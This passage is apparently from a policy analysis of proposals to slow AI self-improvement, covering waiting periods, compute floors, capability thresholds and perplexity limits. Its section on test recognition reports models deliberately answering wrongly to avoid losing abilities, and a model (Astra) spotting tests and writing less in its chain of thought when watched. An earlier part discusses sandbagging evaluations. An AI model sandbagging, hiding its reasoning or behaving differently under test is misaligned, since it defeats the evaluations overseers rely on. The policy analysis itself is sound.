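Training has no obvious last day. Developers keep adjusting a model for weeks or months after the main run, and these adjustments can add much of the model's ability, as they did with DeepSeek-R1. If a 60-day wait starts after the main run, most of it may pass before the model is finished. If it starts at the last adjustment, every later fix restarts the wait, so a company has a reason to delay fixing a safety flaw. Anthropic's promise covers the days "after training". Read literally, this leaves open whether researchers may use an unfinished version earlier. A legislature could forbid that use from the first day of training and start the wait when the company registers a final version. Later changes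 would restart the wait only if they raised the model's measured ability by more than a set amount.

"Advances the frontier" could refer to the company's own best model or to the best model anywhere. Under the second reading, a company in third place would face no wait until it caught up with the leader, which would spare smaller developers but weaken the slowdown. "Significantly greater" raises a different problem, because the result depends on which earlier version is the baseline. Suppose the law requires a wait after a gain of five points on some capability index, and a company improves its model by two points a month. The company never has to wait if the baseline is the previous version, but its third update triggers the rule if the baseline is the last version that completed a wait.

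The statute must also define capability research. Amodei's examples of mundane self-improvement would probably fall under his own ban, since better data filtering makes the next model more capable. The AI Futures Project's wording is broader because it also covers research that a model has only assisted, for example by fixing a bug in a researcher's code. Auditors would have to look at what a model did and decide whether it counts. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this with some practice.

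Another gap arises if the rule binds only the developer that trained a model and not its customers. Two companies could then rent each other's new models on the first day and use them for unlimited research.

Exempting safety research again requires distinguishing it from capability research, which is difficult. No one could have cleanly classified the training method behind ChatGPT as one or the other. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. It also suggests letting a company use compute for AI safety research only if it publishes the results.

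Only Anthropic can currently tell whether it keeps its promise. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Amodei doesn't say whether anyone checks compliance with the 14-day period, records which jobs used the new model or publishes the record. The company also decides which work is exempt. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

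Enforcing a legal limit would still require inside access. In his September essay, Amodei used the SALT arms control agreements as a model for limiting AI self-improvement. Satellites could count missiles, but The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that a data center training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Inspectors would therefore need access to the company's records and staff, or some way to check the chips directly.

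### How much a wait delays the next model

During the waiting period, a company keeps working with its previous model, so how much the wait slows it down depends on how much better the new model is at research.

Suppose that the next model would take T days of research with the new model's help, and that the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one. During a wait of w days, the company achieves what it could have done in w/s days with the new model. It then needs another T − w/s days, so the total is

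w + (T − w/s) = T + w(1 − 1/s).

The wait therefore delays the next model by w(1 − 1/s) days.

| Speed-up from the new model (s) | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3 days | 14 days | 21 days |
| 1.5 | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 3 | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |
| 5 | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

A waiting period barely slows a company if new models help little with research, but the delay approaches the full length of the wait as models take over more of the work. Unlike a speed limit for cars, the rule adjusts to how much the models contribute, which makes it easier to defend when nobody knows how fast self-improvement will become. The AI Futures Project hopes that people who doubt rapid self-improvement will accept its nine-month rule because they should expect it to have little effect.

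The best outside measurement of the speed-up comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Tech Trenches reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. Because the twofold figure is relative to an earlier period, while s is relative to the immediately preceding model, s is probably below 2 today. A 14-day wait would then set Anthropic back by less than a week per model.

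The formula needs adjusting for a wait as long as nine months, because a company may train several models in that time. Suppose it finishes one every three months, and each makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last did. A nine-month wait then keeps the company three models behind, so it works at 1/1.5³, or about 30%, of the speed it could otherwise reach.

Delays also accumulate from one AI model to the next. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimated the total using the group's forecasting model. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) applies the group's latest model to the arrival of artificial superintelligence (ASI).

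| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

A 60-day rule would make a company wait after every new model, but the total delay would be little more than 120 days. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The two sets of results roughly agree, but they are not independent, since both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland's results are medians of wide distributions. He also assumes that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement,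 so a statute with a loose definition of "significantly greater" would achieve less.

Amodei hoped in September that slowing down would give "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not. If each additional day of waiting added as much delay as the first 60 did on average, a year's delay would need a wait of nearly six months. Later days seem to add less, since by Gould and Bostock's figures a 14-day wait gains 2.6 days for each day of waiting and a 60-day wait only 2.1. On this evidence, the AI Futures Project's nine months is much closer to what Amodei's aim requires than his own 60 to 90 days.

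Postponing a training run does even less if research continues. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei calls that delay "very substantial" because US frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is a little higher. Anthropic also used the six weeks to move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems, according to The Straits Times. But a legislature that wants to slow the growth of capability would gain much more by restricting what researchers may use every day than by postponing the start of a training run.

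### Reserving compute for customers and safety research

The AI Futures Project's other proposal limits how much computing power goes into AI research. Frontier companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5% for everything else, including the training of more capable models.

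The 70% floor alone would be enough to slow development. The AI Futures Project adds the safety floor because some safety research needs a lot of compute, and companies would otherwise have little reason to provide it. Companies could also meet the safety floor by giving the compute to outside nonprofits that work on AI safety.

A safety floor would normally require a regulator to judge whether each project was really about safety. The AI Futures Project would avoid that judgment by requiring companies to publish the research they do with the reserved compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay for the work while its competitors got the results for free, so it would have little reason to cheat, and outsiders could notice if it did. The auditor would only have to check that the company published the work.

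A company that had to release all its code would keep its best models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, making the research less relevant to the systems that matter. The AI Futures Project would start with a floor of about 5%, low enough to do no harm if companies used all of it for capabilities. Results would be public by default, and so would the code, apart from approved exceptions such as details of a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors for more redactions, but the auditors would have to make sure that any progress on capabilities became public. Once the arrangement produced useful safety research without much capability research, the floor could rise to 25%.

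This replaces a hard judgment about the purpose of research with an easier one about what a company may keep secret. But publication discourages capability research only to the extent that companies mind sharing it, and a company that is behind might not. People abroad can also read published results. The AI Futures Project accepts this for safety research, but thinks it less desirable for the United States to publish all of its AI research without an international deal.

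The AI Futures Project describes several ways a company could get around the floors. The company could arrange for a "customer" to use its model to produce training data and sell the data back, so that capability work would count as outside business. It could also train its next model on records of what real customers did. The project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data. Auditors with extensive access would check that the outside customers were real. If the penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might suffice.

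A regulator also needs to know whether the floors are working. The AI Futures Project proposes measuring the capabilities of internal models, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and adjusting the percentages accordingly. A company that wanted to avoid stricter percentages could train its models to underperform on those tests, a practice called sandbagging. To detect this, auditors could train a model further on AI research tasks to see what it can do, and use AI to search the company's work for signs of sandbagging.

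The statute would also need to define the total compute used to calculate each share. That total would have to include rented chips, or a company could own the 70% and rent the rest. The statute would need to set an accounting period too. If the period were a year, a company could use its whole 5% on one training run in January and then serve customers until December. If it were an hour, the company would break the law whenever customer demand dropped overnight.

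A 70% floor would also restrain the well-funded start-up that has no customers and escapes SB 53's fines, because the start-up would have to leave 70% of its chips idle until it found outside users.

### Why a fixed share may not keep progress slow

The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of the floors by assuming that they would start once AI could fully automate software engineering. It also assumed that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective share for capability work would be 10%. If a company would otherwise use half its compute for development, its effort would fall to a fifth of what it would be without the floors.

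In the group's projections, most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak. The group thinks it should come later, when models are more powerful, because going too fast is more dangerous then and the models can use the extra time to help with safety research. Compared with the floors, the nine-month rule allows faster progress at first and slower progress later, as the delay formula would suggest.

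A fixed share of compute also becomes a looser limit as total compute grows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a simple model of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. In the model, if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. A fixed share lowers the level of compute but not its growth rate. If a company quadruples its chips in a year, it also quadruples the compute it may use for capability research under a 5% cap. Under that model, the cap would set the company back once, and it would then progress about as fast as before. The SAFE AI Act's draft wording, which would let CAISI limit the rate of growth in inputs, addresses this problem better than a constant percentage does.

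That model assumes, however, that software improvements cannot sustain an accelerating loop without ever more compute, and people who want to pace AI worry about such a loop. If they are right, a company might make rapid progress within its 5%, and a limit on which models may do research would matter more than the compute share. If compute for experiments is the bottleneck, a better AI researcher would spend much of its time waiting for chips, s would stay low, and the compute share would be the more effective rule. Because the two rules protect against different kinds of acceleration, a legislature that didn't know which to expect could use both.

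Lifland now thinks that directly capping the compute companies use for AI research is more promising than blocking models at capability thresholds. Newsom's recommendations for California include a similar power to cap compute, but only for research done by AI. A company under a cap could use the rest of its chips however it chose, but an auditor would again have to decide what counts as AI research.

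### Whether a few months are worth having

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is trivial. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from a system that nobody can stop. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, the total delay would be 6 × 14 = 84 days. If each model doubled the speed of research, the delay formula would give 42 days.

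Lifland agrees that 14 days is too short, but he calls the effect non-negligible and values the practice a company gets in applying such a rule. Amodei presents the rule as a small first step, and The Straits Times reports his view that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. These are reasonable arguments for an experiment but would be poor ones for a law, because companies should already have learned how to run a wait by the time a statute is passed.

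Häggström also objects that Amodei wants the longer wait only if competitors have to observe it too. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay, whatever others do. But a company that waits alone slows the industry only if its rivals depend on its progress. Freedom Bunker notes that Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. The limited effect of waiting alone is a strong argument for a law binding every company, though it doesn't excuse a company from waiting if it believes its own work is that dangerous.

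Much of the disagreement over numbers comes from different views of how hard the safety problem is. Amodei believes a year or two of extra alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, and that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. A wait of six months or more might be enough if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, even the nine-month rule would only gain time for negotiations.

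### Who controls the speed limit

Other critics worry more about the regulator than about the pace. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. According to Freedom Bunker, he sees the regulator as the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei spends pages on making AI trustworthy and none on the officials who could shut it down. He also expects that companies with large legal teams would end up writing the rules and shutting out newcomers. Tech Trenches similarly argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can pay for government testing and evaluators, and get through a 90-day wait, more easily than one trying to catch up.

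The AI Futures Project argues that a government can't use a compute share to punish a company it dislikes, because the share applies equally to every frontier company. An official could still take a bribe to overlook a violation, but a false compute figure is easier to expose than a biased judgment about risk. The same reasoning applies to a fixed waiting period, but less well to Amodei's version, in which an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. A legislature could keep that flexibility and reduce the danger of abuse by setting a maximum wait and requiring any extension to apply to all frontier companies.

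The effect on newcomers depends largely on how the rule defines the frontier. If the waiting period applies only to models better than any existing one, it slows the leaders and makes it easier for newcomers to catch up. Audits and paperwork would still cost a small company proportionally more.

### What slowing would cost the lead over China

Trump rejected a slowdown because he wants America to stay ahead of China. Whether either rule would make America lose its lead depends on how large the lead is and how much of China's progress comes from following American companies.

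ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates from public releases that Chinese models are about six or seven months behind American ones. It would add about two months because American companies often hold back their best models. It estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind if they had no American work to follow. ChinaTalk calls following this work "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding behind a leader. Drafting includes distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, as well as using stolen secrets, published ideas and training materials that become cheaper after a few months.

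The longer estimate starts from AI compute. The Institute for Progress calculates that the top US labs have about 16 times as much as Chinese labs, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation cuts that lead in half. To prevent distillation, American companies have begun hiding their models' detailed reasoning. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic has early evidence that this reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but expects attackers to find ways around it.

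Limits on compute or on the use of AI for research would, in ChinaTalk's judgment, cost the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it. One reason is that each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company that gives up a large share loses less ground than the percentage suggests. The Institute for Progress's figures allow a rough check. Sixteen times is four doublings, so 13 months of lead works out at about three and a quarter months per doubling. A company that cut its development compute to a fifth, as in the earlier example, would lose

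log₂ 5 × 3.25 ≈ 7.5 months,

if the same relation holds for compute inside a company. That is about as long as the present lead. ChinaTalk's more comfortable conclusion therefore depends heavily on Chinese companies slowing down too once they have less to copy. A 60 to 90-day wait looks cheaper, since Lifland's largest figure for it is five months.

Delaying the public release of models doesn't count as pacing, because it does not slow the growth of capability inside American companies. ChinaTalk expects such a delay to roughly preserve the gap or even widen it. If drafting is worth six months to Chinese companies and American companies hold each model back for six more months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from.

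If a company may sell a new model during the waiting period, a Chinese competitor can learn from the model's answers and use it for AI research before the American developer is allowed to. Under the nine-month rule, the competitor could have most of a year's head start. A legislature could prevent this by delaying public release for at least part of the wait, but it would then lose the advantage of letting the public see models before their developers build on them.

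The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. It thinks this leaves room for a temporary slowdown that Washington could reverse if China came close. It also argues that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so racing ahead could give China very powerful systems soon after they are built. Slowing capabilities while improving security, it suggests, might even produce a larger lead at the stage that matters most. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likewise thinks the United States has a large enough lead to take precautions, and other ways to restrain China. Neither source shows that a domestic rule could safely last for years, and the AI Futures Project expects American action alone to gain a year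 or so at most.

### Whether to slow self-improvement at all

Fist and Khan don't think the evidence yet justifies a slowdown. They accept that AI is taking over more research tasks, and they cite a simple METR forecast in which AI automates more than 99% of those tasks by 2032. They are less sure how much this will speed up progress. Anthropic reported that its recent Mythos models had set a new, faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent index showed no acceleration as of August 2026. METR's November findings have since strengthened the case that progress is accelerating, at least inside one company.

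Fist and Khan recommend preparing now and slowing down only if AI research crosses thresholds of severe risk that the government has set in advance. Companies would then get incentives to move people and compute from the riskiest automated research to spreading existing AI through the economy and to safety work that would let further automation continue. They argue that temporary limits on automated AI research therefore need not slow innovation overall.

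In a second article, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues remain unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, partly because a government might regulate badly. They want any measure to target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI. It should also have few drawbacks if the danger proves small, avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and not create a regulator that others could easily misuse.

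A short waiting period does fairly well by those criteria. It leaves companies free to sell existing models and does them little harm if new models add little to research. A 70% floor for outside customers would also encourage the spread of existing AI, but together with the safety floor it would cut capability research sharply even if self-improvement never took off, so it better suits a government that has already seen signs of danger. The AI Futures Project reaches a partly similar conclusion by different reasoning. Its members all want to try moderate measures immediately, including a safety floor of 5 to 20%, but they disagree on whether aggressive limits should begin before AI can fully automate software engineering. Their median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030.

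## Capability thresholds and risk ceilings

Waiting periods and compute shares apply to a frontier company whether its newest model is harmless or dangerous. Other proposals tie the company's duties to what a model can do, or to an estimate of how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. AI companies have included capability thresholds in their own safety policies since 2023, so legislators have examples to copy. But the companies disagree about the threshold that matters most for pacing, the point at which AI automates AI research.

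### Three companies' thresholds for automated research

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each danger the company tracks, including AI self-improvement. At the High level, a model could worsen existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. At the Critical level, a model could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used similar levels. Each company's 2025 policy defined some of these levels by a job that AI can do and others by a multiple of the past rate of progress.

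| Policy | Threshold as a job | Threshold as a pace | Period for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: like giving every researcher a "mid-career research engineer assistant". Critical: a superhuman research scientist | Critical: a new model generation in "1/5th the wall-clock time", for several months | 2024 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Full automation of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" | "Dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling": two years of progress in one | 2018 to 2024 |
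| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Full automation of any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost | Progress "substantially accelerating", for example to twice the earlier rate | 2020 to 2024 |

Anthropic defines effective scaling as the combination of growth in training compute and gains in efficiency. It estimated that the two together had produced about a 35-fold increase per year, so achieving two years of progress in one year would mean roughly a thousandfold increase (35 × 35).

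Suppose a new model makes AI research three times as fast as in each of these comparison periods, and the pace lasts a year. The model would cross Anthropic's upper threshold and Google DeepMind's but fall well short of OpenAI's Critical level. Thresholds that describe jobs can also conflict. A model might make every engineer far more productive but lose track of its task whenever it works alone for a week. It could reach OpenAI's High level without being able to replace the entry-level researcher described in Anthropic's threshold.

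All three definitions count only acceleration caused by AI, so a company that triples its pace by buying chips doesn't meet any of them. An auditor would have to separate AI's contribution from other causes. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was a doubling, with a range of 1.3 to 3, which includes values above and below a twofold threshold. The auditor would still have to subtract the fifth of that acceleration that METR did not attribute to AI.

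The companies can also change the wording of their thresholds. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version compared progress with "historical rates" and no longer gave a figure. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, with a threshold for AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. thezvi points out that Anthropic kept this policy alongside a separate framework it wrote to comply with SB 53. According to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), OpenAI's framework has reserved the right since 2025 to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

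Altman said in September that such frameworks had dealt mainly with deploying finished models, as The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports. OpenAI now also writes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. A law on self-improvement would need a similar check during development.

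### Two scores a statute could use

Legislators could avoid the companies' definitions by choosing a public measure of capability. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the AI Futures Project suggested for monitoring its compute floors. Epoch AI calculates it by assuming that each model has one underlying capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

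1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half marks. Epoch AI fits all the values together from the scores of many models on many benchmarks, then sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150.

The index partly solves the problem of models outgrowing benchmarks, because a harder test can be added without restarting the scale, as long as some models have taken both the old and new tests. But each recalculation can change the score of an unchanged model, so a statute would have to fix the version of the index or let an agency approve updates. The AI Futures Project would include some private benchmarks, so that companies could not train for every test, and would give more weight to risky abilities such as automating AI research.

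Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. At about that time, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by around 8 points a year until spring 2024 and around 15 a year since. At the later rate, the best score would be close to 170 by the end of 2026. A threshold set as a multiple of past progress depends heavily on the comparison period. Twice the earlier rate is 16 points a year, which the industry had nearly reached by 2025, while five times the later rate is 75. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI defined its threshold on this index, but a legislature that copied "twice as fast" from one and "2024" from the other would set a very different threshold from either company's.

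Epoch AI gives an uncertainty range with its scores. If a score could be two points too high or too low, the range would cover four points, or a little over three months of progress at 15 points a year. That is longer than the waiting period Amodei proposes. An index this imprecise could show that one model is a generation ahead of another, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a small update had crossed a threshold.

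METR's task time horizon has a more intuitive unit. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t is

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b describes how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

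Defining a model's time horizon by a 50% success rate is arbitrary. In METR's original 2025 study, the tasks models completed 80% of the time were about a fifth as long as those they completed half the time. If that ratio holds, a model with a 10-hour horizon would complete two-hour tasks 80% of the time, but on the same logistic curve it would reach 99% only on tasks of about three minutes. A law about replacing engineers might reasonably use 80%, while one about cyberattacks might use a much lower success rate because an attacker can try again.

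In February 2026 METR published an estimated time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval ran from 6 to 98 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. According to Fist and colleagues, AI's abilities have doubled about every seven months in software development and about every five months in cybersecurity. The interval for Opus 4.6 covers about four doublings, which is about 28 months of progress at the software rate. Models have improved since then, and to measure them METR needs ever longer tasks, each requiring weeks of expensive human work.

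A statute would therefore have to say which part of the interval counts, because the burden of proof can decide the outcome, as it did with benzene. Suppose the statute blocks models with a horizon above 40 hours, a working week. If the company must show that the whole interval is below 40 hours, a model with a result like the one for Opus 4.6 would be blocked. If the agency must show that the whole interval is above 40 hours, or if only the best estimate counts, the company may go ahead.

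ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* presents the view of Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, that nobody can measure the frontier at all. He is right when a law must distinguish one month's model from the next. But existing measures are good enough for an agency to tell this year's models from those of two years ago, and they could be used to trigger a closer examination.

### When a model recognizes the test

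Both scores are reliable only if the model performs as well as it can, and tests of safeguards are reliable only if it behaves the same way in the test as in normal use. Models can already fail to meet either condition. In 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research gave several models information indicating that a high score in arithmetic would lead their developers to remove some of their abilities. Some of the models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then gave wrong answers on purpose.

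The evidence from 2026 concerns a much stronger model, OpenAI's Astra. Rodriguez reports that safety testers found that around half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested. When they told Astra that someone was reading its chain of thought, where it writes out its reasoning, it wrote much less there. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

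Test recognition also weakens the case for putting numbers on safeguards. If n trials produce no failures, they support an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, but only if the trials resemble real use. A model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test could pass every trial and still fail more often than that in real use.

| Share of tests the model recognizes | Informative trials out of 30,000 | Failure rate the trials can rule out |
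|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 15,000 | Above 1 in 5,000 |
| 90% | 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | 300 | Above 1 in 100 |

The testers also need to know which row they are in, and a model can recognize a test without writing that down.

A model can score below its real ability on a test, but it can hardly score far above it unless it has seen the answers. The result is therefore an estimate of the model's minimum ability, while a law that blocks models above a capability threshold requires an estimate of their maximum ability. The company developing the model has little reason to look for hidden ability, because a low score lets it proceed.

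A legislature could require the company to prove that it tried hard to bring out the model's full ability, for example by training it further on the tested tasks. It could also have evaluators compare the test scores with what the model does in the company's daily work, or refuse to accept good behavior as evidence if the model recognizes too many of the tests. Under a 20% limit on recognized tests, Astra's good behavior would not have counted, whether or not the model was dangerous.

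Such a limit would get harder to meet. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when developers are evaluating or training them and current methods of auditing their alignment to work less well, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If so, a law that requires convincing tests could halt AI development even though no one voted for a halt.

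### Why Amodei prefers thresholds to compute caps

In September, Amodei considered two ways to control the pace of frontier AI development. The government could limit the compute that companies use for capability research, or it could block models that reach a certain capability without safety and security measures to match. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that Amodei now prefers the second option because it rewards companies for making models safer, while a compute cap only slows them down.

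Suppose two companies each train a model that crosses a capability threshold. One has already built good monitoring and protected its model against theft, so it can continue after a short review. The other has to stop until it has done the same. Under a compute cap, both companies would get the same allowance, and the first would gain nothing from its safety work.

Amodei would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, identifies the agency as CAISI. The agency would also set the matching safety requirements, and it could block either training or deployment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Because it could act before any danger was imminent, Parekh calls the combined proposals close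 to a license to train.

The plan specifies who decides and what happens to a company that falls short, but it leaves the measure and the limit to the agency. The agency would need one scale for capability and another for safeguards, and nobody has a good unit for measuring safeguards. It could instead require specific protections, such as a level of security that has withstood a professional attack, but for alignment there may be no protection that works well enough to require. The agency would then have to accept weak evidence or block every model above the capability threshold indefinitely.

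A compute cap avoids that choice because it needs no judgment about safety. Lifland therefore has a reasonable case for preferring caps on research compute, even though they reward safety less. A cap also works before a company knows what its next model can do. A capability threshold applies to a model that at least partly exists, so an agency has to test unfinished versions if it wants to stop training in time.

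How often it would have to test depends on the pace. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a fresh assessment once a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. At 35-fold growth a year, that happens every

ln 4 ÷ ln 35 ≈ 0.39 years,

or nearly five months. At twice that pace, the interval falls to a little over two months, and a thorough evaluation could take up much of it.

Critics also question which companies the system would cover. In a post that Hot Air reprints, one critic says sample legislation circulated by Anthropic applies to models above a threshold of 10^25 training operations, about a hundredth of what current frontier models use. A small company above that threshold would have to pay for testing and might need permission to train its models.

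### OpenAI's shared limits

Hours after Amodei published his essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similarly structured proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" because people might lose control of a system far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards. The test for the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor what the model does.

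Altman and Brockman want to measure capability mainly with perplexity, which they call their closest approximation of a model's IQ, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text that it did not see in training. If the model gave the actual tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln p_N).

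A lower loss (L) is better, and e^(−L) is the probability the model typically assigned to the correct token. OpenAI measures this loss on its own unpublished code. Pachocki, who had proposed the measure on November 22, disclosed losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics, and he expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know which. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76, and it would be about 50% in the range where he expects new abilities.

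The measure is useful to a regulator because it doesn't reach a maximum as soon as models master a list of exam questions. Deliberate underperformance also seems less likely than in a test of behavior, because developers calculate the measure from a model's predictions after the first stage of training, before they train the model to act as an assistant or agent. Tenobrus, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, called the measure a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently (thezvi, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

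But perplexity doesn't measure much of what makes current models capable. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki himself says step-by-step reasoning makes a model drastically more capable without improving its score. According to thezvi, OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A 2023 law that allowed any model up to GPT-4's score would have allowed GPT-5.2 too, with all the abilities OpenAI added after the first stage of training.

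The score also depends on how a company divides text into tokens. If one company's tokens are 25% longer than another's, the same file contains 20% fewer tokens. Two models that predict the whole file equally well would then score 0.80 and 1.00, a larger gap than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A regulator could correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, but it would also need a common set of test documents that no company had trained on. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Microsoft's AI chief, who says the companies' scores are not directly comparable, and researchers at Google DeepMind, who say a low score does not prove accuracy.

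Another difficulty Pachocki mentions is that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Even a perfect reader could not predict everything that comes next in a text, so the score has a floor. As models approach it, he expects smaller improvements in the score to mean larger gains in intelligence. Equal steps on the scale would therefore allow increasingly large steps in capability when caution matters most.

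The larger gap is in enforcement. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay gives governments no specific role and does not say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Pachocki's earlier post gave examples of a milestone, including a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which watch a model's written reasoning. But Reuters found that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would check, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Altman called the essay "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

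OpenAI was once more specific about institutions. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, backed by a new organization. OpenAI also expected the world to need an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Three and a half years later, the company has a possible unit for measuring that growth, but its newer essay doesn't include an authority to carry out inspections.

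In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, Pachocki says he wants a standard to set a first limit, in a measure that people can track across companies, and to state concretely what a company must achieve to pass that limit. Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step toward a common measure of capability, and the two companies' plans could fit together if Congress or an agency turned an agreed limit into a rule. Without such a rule, a company under commercial pressure could leave the agreement whenever its rivals seemed about to.

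### How a risk ceiling works

Capability is still only a proxy for danger. Two equally capable models can carry very different risks if one company monitors its model closely and the other does not. The AI Futures Project's fourth proposal would regulate the risk directly. Companies could do as they liked as long as the estimated chance of their work causing an existential catastrophe stayed below a maximum.

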